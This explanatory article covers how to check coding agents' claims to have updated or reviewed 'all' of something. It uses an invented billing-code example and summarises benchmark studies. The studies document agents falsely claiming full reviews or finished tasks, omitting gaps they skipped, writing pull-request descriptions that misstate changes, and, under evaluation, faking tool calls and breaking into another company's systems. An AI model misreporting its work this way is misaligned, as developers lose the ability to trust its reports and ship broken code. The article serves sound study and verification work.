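# Checking an AI Agent's Claim That It Fixed, Updated or Handled Everything

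## What an agent asserts when it says "all"

A coding agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out programming tasks on a real set of files. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are two examples. A developer describes the task in ordinary language, and the agent reads code, edits it and runs commands until the model outputs no further steps. The files are usually in a repository, a project's folder together with the recorded history of its changes. Each recorded state is a commit. Most repositories also contain tests, small programs that run part of the code and compare the result with an expected one.

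*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles a request. The program sends the developer's request to the model, which returns either a final message or a request to use a tool, such as a command that lists a directory. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of requesting a tool. Bolin's example is "I added the architecture.md you asked for". Every turn ends with such a message, although in many tasks the real product is the edited code on disk.

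Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a similar loop, with tools for reading, searching and editing files and for running any command the developer could run. Claude Code also writes each message, tool use and result to a log file on the developer's machine. A checker, meaning whichever program, model or person decides whether a claim holds, can therefore compare the closing message with the log. The model may not have access to the full record when it writes that message, because both products replace a conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long for the model to take in, and a Claude Code subagent (a helper that does part of the work separately) returns only a summary.

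An agent's closing message, or report, often contains a completeness claim, which states that something holds for every member of a group. Examples are "updated all callers", "fixed every occurrence of the old address" and "all edge cases handled". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 claims that agents made to real developers and admitted were wrong or unsupported when the developers challenged them. The largest of its eleven subtypes, with 110 of the 339 claims, is overstated completeness, in which the agent claims that a whole collection or implementation is finished while an identifiable part of it is not. The collection excludes claims that nobody challenged, so this share describes only the mistakes that users noticed. In a separate sample, 162 of 435 reports contained at least one unfaithful claim, not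 necessarily about completeness.

### An invented example

In an invented example, a company's billing program, written in Python, has a function `send_invoice` that takes a customer and an amount. The company begins to bill in several currencies, and a developer asks an agent to add a required `currency` argument to the function and update all callers, so that each invoice goes out in the customer's billing currency. A call site is a place where the program calls a function, and the code containing it is a caller. The program has 50 call sites for `send_invoice`, each in a different function, so there are also 50 callers.

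| Call sites | Kind of call | What the code looks like | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Direct, by the function's name | `send_invoice(customer, total)` | Added a currency to all 40, the wrong one in 3 |
| 4 | Through an alias, a second name for the function | `bill(customer, total)`, after `import send_invoice as bill` | Nothing |
| 3 | Through a dispatch table, which maps keys to functions | `ACTIONS["invoice"](customer, total)` | Nothing |
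| 2 | Through a name that the program builds while running | `getattr(billing, "send_" + kind)(customer, total)` | Nothing |
| 1 | In a generated file that version control ignores | `send_invoice(customer, total)`, in a file that a build script writes | Nothing |

The agent searches the repository's text for direct calls, finds 40 and edits each one. In three of them it hard-codes US dollars, although the customers there pay in euros. It then reports that it "updated all callers".

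Of the 50 call sites, 37 now behave as the developer wanted. The ten untouched calls leave out a required argument. Python raises an error for this only when the program reaches the call, so each will fail the first time it runs, which could be months away for a dispatch-table entry that handles year-end invoices. The three hard-coded calls send invoices in the wrong currency without raising an error.

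### One counterexample is enough

A completeness claim has two parts. The domain is the group that "all" or "every" ranges over, and the condition is what the claim attributes to each member of that group. With D for the domain and P for the condition, the claim has the form

∀x ∈ D: P(x)

or, in words, "for every x in D, P is true of x". Its denial is that at least one x in D lacks P. Any such x is a counterexample, and a single one refutes the claim. One unchanged alias call makes "updated all callers" false, however good the other 49 may be.

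A developer who hears that an agent "updated the callers" may allow for one that it missed, but "updated all the callers" allows no exceptions. A claim of completeness doesn't need the word "all". Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch (a parallel line of the repository's history) to a server and reported "Done". The pull request, the proposal to add the work to the project, tracked a branch in a different copy of the repository and had received nothing. By reporting "Done", the agent claimed to have completed everything the developer asked for, which included delivering the changes.

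Confirming the claim takes much more work than refuting it. The checker must either examine every member of the domain and find that each one satisfies the condition, or prove the condition for an arbitrary member without relying on anything specific to that member, which proves it for all of them. A proof needs an exact statement of what the code should do, and for many everyday changes nobody has written one.

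A claim of "all" is also less likely to be true when the change is larger. Suppose an agent correctly handles each place the change should reach, in the code or its surrounding files, with probability 0.99, and that its mistakes are independent. It then handles all 50 places correctly with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.61, and all 500 places in a larger change with probability of about 0.007. Real mistakes are not independent, since an agent that overlooks one alias call will probably overlook all four. The arithmetic still shows roughly how an agent can be right about nearly every place and usually wrong about "all".

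A universal statement about an empty domain is true, because no counterexample can exist. An agent that searches for the misspelling `send_invioce` and gets no results can truthfully report that it updated every match. Likewise, "all tests pass" is true when the test program found no tests to run. A checker should therefore count the members of the domain before checking whether the claim holds for them.

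A claim can also be true even if the agent lacked grounds for it. Suppose a second billing program had only the 40 direct calls and every customer paid in dollars. The same agent would run the same search, make the same edits and send the same report, and the report would be true. The work logs would look alike in both cases. Yang and colleagues therefore separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims whose scope or certainty goes beyond what the records establish, and they warn that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false.

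*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) instead counts an agent as overclaiming when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. This definition is attractive because applying it doesn't require guessing at intent or judging the quality of the work. But under it, the agent in the invented example did not overclaim about the ten calls it never saw, since nothing in its context contradicted "all". A wider usage also counts a report that the final state of the files contradicts, so "updated all callers" is plainly an overclaim. The wider usage is the relevant one for the developer deciding whether to release the billing program.

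### Three ways for the claim to be false

Examining every member of a domain D requires a list of them. The list that a search or analysis produces is the candidate list, L. Checking each entry shows that the condition holds for everything on L, but this establishes the original claim only if L includes every member of D.

Recall and precision measure how close a list comes to the true set of places. Recall is the share of the true places that the list contains, |L ∩ D| / |D|. Precision is the share of the list's entries that are true places, |L ∩ D| / |L|. In the invented case, all 40 entries are real calls, so precision is 100%, while recall is 40/50, or 80%. Poor precision wastes the checker's time on false leads, but poor recall does more damage to a completeness claim because nothing in the list shows that a place is missing. The claim "this list contains every call site" is itself a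 completeness claim, so it needs its own justification before it can support another.

The set of things that "all" covers may be too narrow from the start. In one session that Yang and colleagues analysed, the task was to provide a dropdown menu on a web page. The agent changed a form component and the server code behind it, saw the build succeed and reported "All changes are in place". The page also had separate inline controls for adding and editing entries, and these still used text inputs. The agent had treated the form as everything the developer wanted changed.

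Search tools can narrow a domain without anyone intending it. According to Debian's manual page *RG(1)*, the text-search program ripgrep (`rg`) by default skips hidden files, binary files and anything excluded by `.gitignore`, the file in which a project lists what version control should leave out. OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* contains a prompt that instructs the model to prefer `rg` for text searches. An agent following that prompt in the billing repository would miss the generated file, even though that file calls the function directly by name.

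An agent can have the right domain in mind and still work from a list that omits some of its members. Another agent in the same study raised a service's default limit on query results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh and search again to see all the high-severity and critical findings. But the page's ordinary search and its refresh search each passed an explicit limit of 100, which overrode the new default. The agent had overlooked these two searches, which determined what the user would see. An agent can miss the nine calls to `send_invoice` through aliases, dispatch tables and run-time names in the same way. Anyone would count them as calls to the function, but a search for direct calls does not return them.

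A place can also be on the list but handled wrongly. An agent that was adding an explanatory tooltip to several parts of an interface reported "7 locations updated" and included a chart button among them. Yang and colleagues found that the agent had created the shared tooltip component and imported it into the button's file but had never made the button display it, so users would not see the change there. The three hard-coded currencies are the same kind of fault.

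Sorting the faults matters because each kind needs a different check. The checker goes back to the request to catch a narrow domain, searches by other methods to find missing members, and looks at each entry to find wrong treatment. Repeating the agent's own search returns 40 calls with three arguments each and exposes none of the 13 faults. The boundaries between the kinds are not perfectly sharp. The generated file may have fallen outside the agent's domain or dropped off its list, depending on what the agent took "all callers" to cover, and that may not be clear from its log.

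### Restating the claim so that somebody can check it

"Updated all callers" is too vague to check. The checker has to restate it to specify which callers it covers and what must be true of each one, and makes most of these decisions before searching.

The domain of "all" should come from the developer's request, not from the agent's report. If "callers" means the callers that the agent found, the claim is nearly true by construction, and it leaves out the ten unchanged calls. Requests are often vague, and then the checker has to work out the domain from their purpose. The billing developer wants every invoice to carry the right currency, so any call that can send an invoice counts, whatever syntax it uses.

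A distinction from requirements engineering, the study of how to specify what software should do, helps explain why the request is the better source. Jackson and Zave divided specification sentences into indicative ones, which describe how things are, and optative ones, which describe how things ought to be. A University of Waterloo page on Berry and Kamsties's paper *The Dangerous 'All' in Specifications* (2000) relates Rupp and Goetz's observation that some specification sentences with words like "all", "each", "never" and "always" are dangerous because they are usually untrue. The dangerous sentences all turned out to be indicative. A developer's request to "update all callers" is optative and cannot be false, but the agent's report that it "updated all callers" is an indicative statement about the same callers, so it can be.

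The claim also needs to specify which version of the code it covers. *Impact Is Not Invalidation* (2026) distinguishes whether a new commit makes a stored statement about a repository false from whether it changes the program's behaviour. A commit can make a statement about a name false without changing behaviour, and it can also change behaviour without affecting a given statement. In the billing program, a colleague might merge a fifty-first call, written in the old two-argument form, while the agent is working. "All callers" could then be true of the commit the agent started from but false of the program the company runs.

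Whether an agent's claim is true also depends on which copy of the work has the change. Yang and colleagues report a case in which an agent pushed a fix and said it was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the fix existed. In another case, an agent called production "deployed and healthy" based on a health check of an older commit. Naming the commit quickly exposes both mistakes.

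Then come the exclusions, each of them written down. Four kinds recur:

- Generated files. Editing one by hand is usually pointless, since the next build overwrites it. The call inside it still runs, however, so the right course in the billing program is to change the build script and regenerate the file, and to keep the call in the domain.
- Vendored code, meaning copies of other people's libraries kept inside the repository. A team may prefer not to touch these, but a vendored plugin that calls `send_invoice` will break all the same.
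- Other repositories. If a second program in the company imports the billing code, no search of the first repository will list its calls.
- Documentation. An example in a manual never runs, and whether it counts depends on whether the developer cares about readers who copy it.

Developers often don't mean "all" literally, and one who asks for updated callers may not be thinking of an abandoned script from years ago. That is a reason to list the script as an exclusion, which the developer can accept or reject, rather than leave the domain vague. Smyth and colleagues do this in OverclaimBench, their suite of five file-review tasks. They fix the list of files before any agent starts and state what falls outside it. In the task of reviewing mathematical proofs, the list includes 240 proof files and excludes two other files, a set of conventions and a running log.

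The remaining part of the claim is the condition, which ordinary verbs can leave ambiguous. "Updated" could mean that the agent edited the call, that the call now passes three arguments, or that the third argument is the customer's billing currency. In the invented case, 40 call sites meet each of the first two readings, but only 37 meet the third, which is the one the developer needs. "Reviewed" is similarly ambiguous. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if at least one line found in no other file entered the model's context, because a filename or a command in the log does not show that the model received any of the contents. This test is deliberately generous, and 17.8% of the runs that touched every file had read less than half of the lines. Smyth and colleagues apply a stricter standard to the defects they planted in the files, counting a defect as read only if every line needed to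 recognise it appeared in the tool output.

Even that falls short of a review. When a model was asked to sign off a single faulty proof, in the runs where it approved the proof it had restated the faulty step in its correct form, and so found nothing to object to. A program can therefore check some conditions against a log, but others require a test of the result. A restated claim should make clear which kind of condition it relies on.

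For the billing program, the outcome might be: "At the commit proposed for release, every expression that calls `send_invoice` at runtime passes the billing currency of the customer being invoiced. This includes the expression in the generated file and excludes documentation and other repositories." This is longer than "updated all callers", but it is specific enough for a checker to start work.

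Yang and colleagues recommend that a completion claim identify the artifact or revision it concerns, the conditions of the check, the record that supports it and whatever remains unverified. They present this as a design proposal whose effect on developers' decisions still needs testing. In a claim scoped this way, an agent would state which items the claim covers, how it listed them and what it left unchecked. When the invented agent wrote "all", it already had the information to report instead that it had changed the 40 direct calls a text search found in tracked files, that it had not looked for indirect calls or searched ignored files, and that it had not compared the currencies with the customers' accounts.

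### Which domains allow a complete list

How far a checker can get depends above all on whether anyone can list the domain in full.

| Claim | Domain | Can anyone list it? | Strongest check available |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Every occurrence of a string" | Each position in a fixed set of files, at a fixed commit, where the string appears | Yes | Search every file again, ignored and hidden ones included, and account for each match that remains |
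| "All callers" | Each call site from which the running program can reach the function | In part; it depends on the language and on how the program makes its calls | Where possible, an analysis that misses no call of the kinds it covers, then an inspection of every site |
| "Every file reviewed" | Each file on a list fixed in advance | Yes | Compare the list with the log of what the agent read; plant known defects to test the quality of the reading |
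| "All edge cases" | Each input and starting state that the code should handle | Rarely; the number is usually enormous or unlimited | Proof against a written specification, or an exhaustive run where the domain is small |
| "No behaviour changed" | Each input and starting state, for the old and the new version together | Rarely | Proof that the two versions are equivalent; failing that, a comparison of their outputs on the same inputs |

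Claims about strings are easy to check because all the text is there to search. The danger is mistaking a claim in this row for one in the row below. "Replaced every occurrence of `send_invoice(`" can be true, and completely checked, even if calls through `bill` and `ACTIONS["invoice"]` remain unchanged. A developer who wanted the callers updated may well take this to mean that they all were.

Callers are harder to find because calls happen when a program runs, and the source code only partly shows which calls will occur. In many statically typed languages, adding a required argument to a function makes the compiler reject direct calls that lack it, so the error messages list those calls. Python itself doesn't check this before the program runs. An expression such as `"send_" + kind` becomes a function name only once `kind` has a value, which may come from a database or a user.

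File reviews, unlike the other rows, have to be checked against the log, because the final files do not show whether the agent read them. For edits, the final files are better evidence, because the log can record an edit as successful even when the edit is wrong.

Claims about all edge cases are hard to check because there are so many possible inputs. A function of two 64-bit integers has 2¹²⁸ of them, around 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is too many for any computer to test. A claim can be checkable if it names a narrower domain. "`send_invoice` formats the amount correctly for every currency code on the standard list" covers at most a couple of hundred codes, and a test can try them all for a fixed amount. The claim doesn't cover negative amounts or customers whose accounts have no currency, so passing that test doesn't justify reporting "all edge cases handled".

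"No behaviour changed" has the same unlistable domain, and its condition is also ambiguous because somebody has to decide what counts as behaviour. Return values certainly do, but error messages, log entries, timing and the order of database writes possibly do too. In the billing program the claim would be false, since the developer asked for a change in behaviour. A useful version would be that every customer who was already paying in dollars receives the same invoice as before. A checker can start to test that by running the old and new code on last month's invoices and comparing the results.

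## How often agents report complete work that is incomplete

Measuring how often agents falsely claim complete work requires a list, made in advance, of everything the agent should cover and a record of what it did cover. OverclaimBench, by Smyth and colleagues, uses file review, which provides both. In each of its five scenarios, an agent examines a folder of files and writes a one-page brief. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped the review, so an agent that skips files without saying so has omitted information the user requested.

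| Scenario | Material under review | Files that count | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit | Code of a billing service | 100 | 4, including full card numbers that the service stores and returns |
| Infrastructure review | Configuration of a company's cloud systems | 100 | 1, a fraud alarm whose response is switched off |
| Release check | Code of a payments service | 221 | 4, including a batch operation that authorises only the first account |
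| Proof review | Mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 incorrect proof steps |
| Sprint planning | A software team's list of pending work | 519 | 3, including a backup job that reports success while failing |

Smyth and colleagues tested twelve models. Eight were proprietary, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and each ran in its maker's own command-line agent. The other four were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each scenario 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. Every scenario's files fit within the proprietary models' limits on how much text they can take in at once. The largest set fills 76% of the smallest limit, so those agents did not have to skip files for lack of room.

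A program applied the one-unique-line rule to determine which files the agent had touched. If any file was untouched, a language model (Claude Opus 4.8) judged whether the agent had falsely claimed a full review, disclosed the gap or left it unmentioned. The judge was given the agent's final message, its saved report and the list of touched and untouched files. Reading only part of a touched file never counted against an agent.

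Agents left at least one file untouched in 774 of the 1,140 runs (67.9%). In 409 of those runs (52.8%), the agent explicitly claimed a full review. It did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%) and disclosed it in 152 (19.6%). Counting both false claims and silence, agents misled the user in 80.4% of the incomplete runs, or 55% of all runs.

The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 misled only by falsely claiming a full review, which it did in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs. Grok 4.6 made a false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs but didn't mention the gap in another 54. A checker who looks only for false statements would rate Grok far better than Opus, although Grok's users learned of the gap less often. Within the Claude and GPT families, the more capable models were no more likely to disclose gaps.

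In one proof review, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single file and reported that it had read all 240 in full. In a release check, Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files but claimed to have read all 221, "not a sample". The only planted defect it missed was in one of the 46 files it never opened.

An agent can make a true statement that leaves out what it didn't check. In a release check, GPT-5.6-terra accurately reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules." But compiling a file doesn't show its contents to the model, and the model never saw the contents of 85 of the files. It claimed completeness by a weaker standard than the one the user cares about. In another run, Opus 5 reported that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, gave the count for each folder and identified the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. It found two of the three planted defects, and the user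 knew where to look for others.

### Whether the false claims hide anything

Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the planted defects (720 of 1,237), while agents that touched every file missed 32.4% (342 of 1,055), which suggests that the skipped files mattered. These totals count each defect once per run. Agents that left a gap unmentioned missed 42.0%. Those that admitted a gap had the highest rate, 76.8%, but they had warned their users.

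These differences come partly from the mix of scenarios. Smyth and colleagues pooled the scenarios for these rates, and admissions were most common in the proof review, where defects were harder to find. The ratio of 1.8 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of skipping files. The link between reading and finding defects is clearer. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read every relevant line, and 1.8% of the others. Agents that touched every file still missed about a third of the defects, so even a true claim to have touched every file is weak assurance.

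### Sending helpers to read the files

Smyth and colleagues tested whether giving parts of the review to subagents would help, in a separate experiment of 1,200 runs. Three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models attempted each of the five scenarios 20 times with an instruction to use subagents for substantial parts of the work, and 20 times with an instruction not to use them.

| | Subagents prohibited | Subagents required |
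|---|---|---|
| Average share of files touched | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Average share of lines read | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews, of 600 runs | 342 | 195 |
| Misleading reports, as a share of incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last two rows move in opposite directions. Requiring subagents made incomplete reviews rarer, so fewer users received a misleading report, but agents were less likely to disclose the incomplete reviews that remained. Most of this increase in nondisclosure came from the Claude models, because the GPT models were already above 90%. The sets of incomplete reviews being compared also differ, with Opus 5 having 28 without subagents and 6 with them. A lead agent that sees only its subagents' summaries may not know which files they skipped, though the experiment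 did not test this explanation.

### How far the OverclaimBench rates carry

Smyth and colleagues made the five scenarios demanding, with large collections, nested folders and defects whose evidence is spread over several files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce the behaviour. They refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model or its maker. The 67.9% rate comes from long, tedious reviews, and they warn against generalising it to all agent tasks.

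The judge is a model made by the same company as three of the models it judged. It classified each of the 774 incomplete runs eight more times and gave the same verdict all eight times for 705 of them. When those verdicts were resampled, the misleading share stayed between 80.5% and 81.7%. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that human readers would agree with it. Most of the changes in its verdicts were between a false claim and silence, so the combined share is more stable than the separate shares for each.

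OverclaimBench also misses some false claims because it counts a file as covered once the agent has touched it, even if the agent read only part of it. In one proof review, GPT-5.6-sol touched all 240 files but read only 57% of the lines, and it reported that it had read all 240. OverclaimBench classes that run as complete, so in this respect the published rates are probably too low.

### Claims that a whole task is done

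Most closing messages don't list files. They state that the task is finished, and two benchmarks compare such statements with what happened.

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well coding agents build or improve other agents. Ten tasks were to build a new agent from a written requirement, ten were to add features to existing agent products, and five were to raise a score on a benchmark. Five models attempted all 25 tasks in Codex. Each could test its work on a few visible cases and was then scored on hidden ones. The new agents averaged only 11.2 out of 100.

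The researchers compared the builders' final reports with the builders' own logs, files and test feedback. AI agents labeled the failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels. The records contradicted 6 of 42 reports on new agents and 3 of 19 on benchmark improvement, or 9 of 61 in total. In all nine, the builder claimed the work was complete. The records contradicted none of the reports in which a builder admitted partial failure.

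A builder's records don't contain the hidden cases, so it can report success without contradicting anything it has seen. This helps explain why the rate is only 15% despite such weak results. Eleven builders finished development with at least 90 points on the visible cases, but the agents they delivered averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. The delivered agents also made false reports. In 13 of the 33 feature-task runs that delivered something, the resulting agent reported outcomes inconsistent with its own logs or state. One of these agents, built to document the impact of code changes, left four of its five required output categories empty on every hidden case and declared its run complete.

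*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tests agents that help simulated patients obtain care, for instance by finding out which insurer pays for a walker, getting a prescription and placing the order. Each of its 47 cases has a list of required outcomes that the agent cannot see. Fourteen models tried each case three times, and 1,053 of the 1,974 runs missed at least one required outcome.

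Reviewers who could not see the model, the case or the grade classified each agent's closing summary. Of the 717 summaries that clearly claimed completion, 233 (32%) came from runs that had missed something. This count excludes a further 34% of summaries, which mixed finished and open work. The first two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.48, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and others settled their disagreements. Claude Opus 5's completion claims were true 88% of the time, compared with 30% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

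The 32% figure also depends on what counts as complete. Of the 921 runs that reached every outcome, 254 broke a procedural rule, most often by acting without required permission. A patient who expects "handled" to include asking for consent would consider more of the claims false.

The BABA-Bench figure is the share of completion claims that are false, which is what a user reading an agent's report wants to know. The 52.8% in OverclaimBench is the share of incomplete runs that end in a false claim. The comparable share in BABA-Bench is 22%, or 233 false claims in about 1,050 incomplete runs. The share of completion claims that are false cannot be calculated for OverclaimBench, because its judge did not classify the reports of agents that touched every file.

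### Descriptions that don't match the code

When an agent proposes changes through a pull request, it usually writes the description that reviewers read first. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 such requests by five agents in public repositories. They scored each description from 0 to 1 with a formula:

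s = 0.3·(scope) + 0.4·(file types) + 0.3·(task type)

The scope term reflects whether the description's length suits the amount of code changed. The file-type term reflects whether the request modifies the kinds of file it mentions, such as tests, and the task-type term reflects whether the wording fits the kind of task. A score below 0.61 marks a serious mismatch. The formula flagged 406 requests (1.7%), with rates ranging from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

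On 600 requests that two of the researchers labelled by hand, the formula had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548, so about a quarter of its flags were wrong and it missed nearly half of the serious mismatches. Correcting for both errors would give roughly 550 requests with serious mismatches, or 2.4%, though the 600 were a stratified sample and the correction is rough. The formula can hardly detect a missed caller, because a description of a migration that changed most of the files but overlooked a few would still mention the right kinds of file and suit the size of the change.

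The researchers classified 432 partly or wholly misaligned requests by hand, according to the type of mismatch. In 45.4% of them, the description claimed changes that the code did not contain. This is a share of the 432, which include milder cases, and not of the 406. Another 18.8% of the 432 contained only generic or placeholder text. Developers accepted 28.3% of the flagged requests and 80.0% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for agent, task type and size of change, but it doesn't show that the descriptions caused the rejections, since unfinished work tends to be both poorly described and unlikely to be accepted.

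### False generalisations before the report

An agent can also be wrong about whether it has covered everything long before it writes a report. In *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for false statements in the reasoning text that models produce between actions. They ran four open-weight models on 100 programming tasks each and used a language model to extract 76,537 statements about the existing code, the requirements or a possible fix. A second agent checked each statement against the original repository and library documentation and refuted 11.2%. A manual check upheld 86.3% of a sample of those refutations, so the researchers estimated that at least 9.6% of the statements were false.

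Of the 773 false statements confirmed by hand, 24.7% were overgeneralisations, claims that were true only under some conditions but were stated too broadly. Another 10.7% were omissions, which left out cases that also applied. One model assumed that a permission check guarded all updates to a playlist, but it guarded only changes to the tracks. The resulting patch let other users overwrite the description of a public playlist.

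An agent can also apply a rule too broadly. In one task, an agent was changing how Ansible, a tool for configuring computers, checks rules in the Linux firewall `iptables`, which groups its rules into chains. The agent reasoned that after every failed rule check, the program must check that the chain exists. The checking agent used the `iptables` manual and an experiment to show that this is necessary only for chains that users define. The researchers then replayed the run and explained the distinction to the agent just before it submitted its patch. The agent removed the redundant check for built-in chains and solved the task.

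False statements were almost as common in successful runs, 96.7% of which contained at least one, so counting them does little to predict failure. But a few were important. The researchers traced 127 of 188 failed patches to at least one false statement, and when they corrected such statements one at a time, the agent fixed the linked defect in 89.0% of cases. The study excluded statements about the agent's own edits, so it doesn't measure false reports, but it does identify a source of them, because an agent that wrongly believes a guard covers all updates will probably report that it does.

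### Which figures concern completeness

| Source | What makes a claim false | Count | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent claims a full review but left a file untouched | 409 of 774 incomplete reviews | Completeness, over a fixed list |
| Wang and colleagues, AgentSWE | The builder's own records contradict its claim of completion | 9 of 61 final reports | Success in general |
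| Vasudevan and colleagues | The agent claims the case is complete but missed a required outcome | 233 of 717 clear completion claims | Success of a whole task |
| Gong and colleagues | The description doesn't fit the changed code | 406 of 23,247 pull requests | Any mismatch |
| Wang and colleagues, on reasoning | Evidence refutes a statement about the code or the task | At least 9.6% of 76,537 statements | Beliefs, some of them about "all" |

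Of these studies, only OverclaimBench isolates claims about every item in a list, and its items are files to read. None of the studies measures how often "updated all callers" is false in ordinary programming work, which would require a full list of the callers in each project.

Model developers also test for false reports, under their own labels. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its system cards (the safety reports that accompany a release) for the Claude 5 models. Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding traffic. Both labels also cover an agent that falsely reports fixing a single bug, so neither is specific to claims of having handled everything.

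General honesty results are a poor guide to how often agents report incomplete work as complete. For example, Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, meaning it more often follows system prompts that ask it to assert things it knows to be false. But an agent that wrongly reports "all callers updated" has usually received no such instruction.

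### Why agents claim more than they did

The most directly supported explanation is that training rewards agents for appearing to succeed. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores each attempt and the model becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If the grader reads only the final message, a confident account of unfinished work can score higher than an honest one. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's earlier model o3 made false claims about its own actions, which OpenAI attributed to graders of this kind. OpenAI's account is good evidence about o3 but only suggestive about other models. OpenAI has since trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, yet the three GPT-5.6 models misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs.

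The grader may also never have rewarded a false report. If the training tasks were easy enough that models always did the work they reported, training would not have distinguished finishing the work from claiming to have finished it, and the difference would appear only later, on longer tasks. Smyth and colleagues offer this as an interpretation, and their experiments cannot separate it from the first possibility.

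Some agents appear to act on what they expect a grader to see. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Smyth and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. A hacking evaluation is very different from a routine code change, but the finding matters to anyone who checks an agent's report against a log, because that check works only if the log is genuine.

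Tedium is another possible explanation for overclaiming. Reading 500 files takes far more work than reading five, but claiming to have read them all is equally easy. This fits METR's finding of more cheating on its hardest tasks, and the failure of simpler collections to elicit overclaiming. However, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. Tedium may therefore explain why agents skip files better than it explains what they report afterwards.

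Agents also stop early. In BABA-Bench, 744 of the 1,053 incomplete runs ended because the agent closed the case with required work still open, and only 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. Nearly all the agents that stopped early had done some of the work. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached every outcome without breaking a rule rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Many of the agents that stopped early probably did so because they did not know what work remained, so they could not have reported it.

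Ignorance is a less plausible explanation for overclaiming in OverclaimBench, because the agent could list the files and the log recorded which ones it had opened. An agent may still not realise its work is incomplete when it has read the material without really checking it. For example, the runs that approved the single faulty proof also stated that every step was justified, although the faulty step was the only one in the file with no justification. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the model recognised a familiar argument instead of checking the one it was given, but they have not established this.

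## Finding every occurrence by text search and reference lookup

To check an agent's claim that it "updated all callers", a developer needs a list of callers that doesn't depend on the agent's own search. Three kinds of tool can produce a candidate list within seconds or minutes, though each misses different places. Text search compares characters, syntax-tree search compares the structure of code, and reference lookup finds the places that refer to a particular symbol (a named thing in a program, such as a function or variable).

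### How each tool builds its list

ripgrep's *User Guide* describes the steps of a text search. The program walks through the current folder, drops the files that its filters exclude, reads each remaining file line by line and prints every line that matches the pattern. It needs no preparation, and it works on any language, on code too broken to run, and on comments, manuals and configuration files. Because it compares only characters, it returns a log message that happens to mention `send_invoice()` and omits the call `bill(customer, total)`.

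Semgrep's *Stop grepping code*, a post by the maker of a competing tool, lists the usual failures of searching for a function's name followed by its arguments in brackets. The search misses calls whose arguments run over several lines and calls made through an import alias, and it wrongly matches the name inside log messages. Searching for just `send_invoice(` finds the multi-line calls, as long as the name and opening bracket are on the same line. Searching for `send_invoice` without the bracket also finds the import line that creates the alias `bill` and the table entries that store the function. Those lines aren't calls, but the checker can use them to work out what else to search for. No search for the full name can find `"send_" + kind`, because the full name doesn't appear in that expression.

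A syntax-tree search first parses each file into a tree whose nodes stand for calls, arguments, assignments and so on. The user writes a pattern as a fragment of code with wildcards, and the tool returns the nodes with the same shape. In ast-grep, a dollar sign followed by capital letters matches any single node, so `send_invoice($CUSTOMER, $AMOUNT)` matches a call to `send_invoice` with two arguments, however the programmer broke the lines. It doesn't match the name in a comment or a string. But ast-grep works only on syntax, and its *Comparison With Other Frameworks* warns that it may miss matches for that reason. It can't tell that `bill` is another name for `send_invoice`.

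According to Semgrep's *Pattern syntax*, a pattern for a function also matches calls made through an import alias, and the tool can substitute a known constant for a variable before comparing. Its type information is limited and doesn't extend across files. Semgrep's *Data flow overview* states that the analysis is not guaranteed to be sound, meaning it may miss behaviour, and that it ignores the effects of functions like `eval`, which run text as code.

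A search can also return nothing because its pattern is faulty. ast-grep's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a common case, where a user trying to match part of an expression writes a fragment that isn't valid code by itself.

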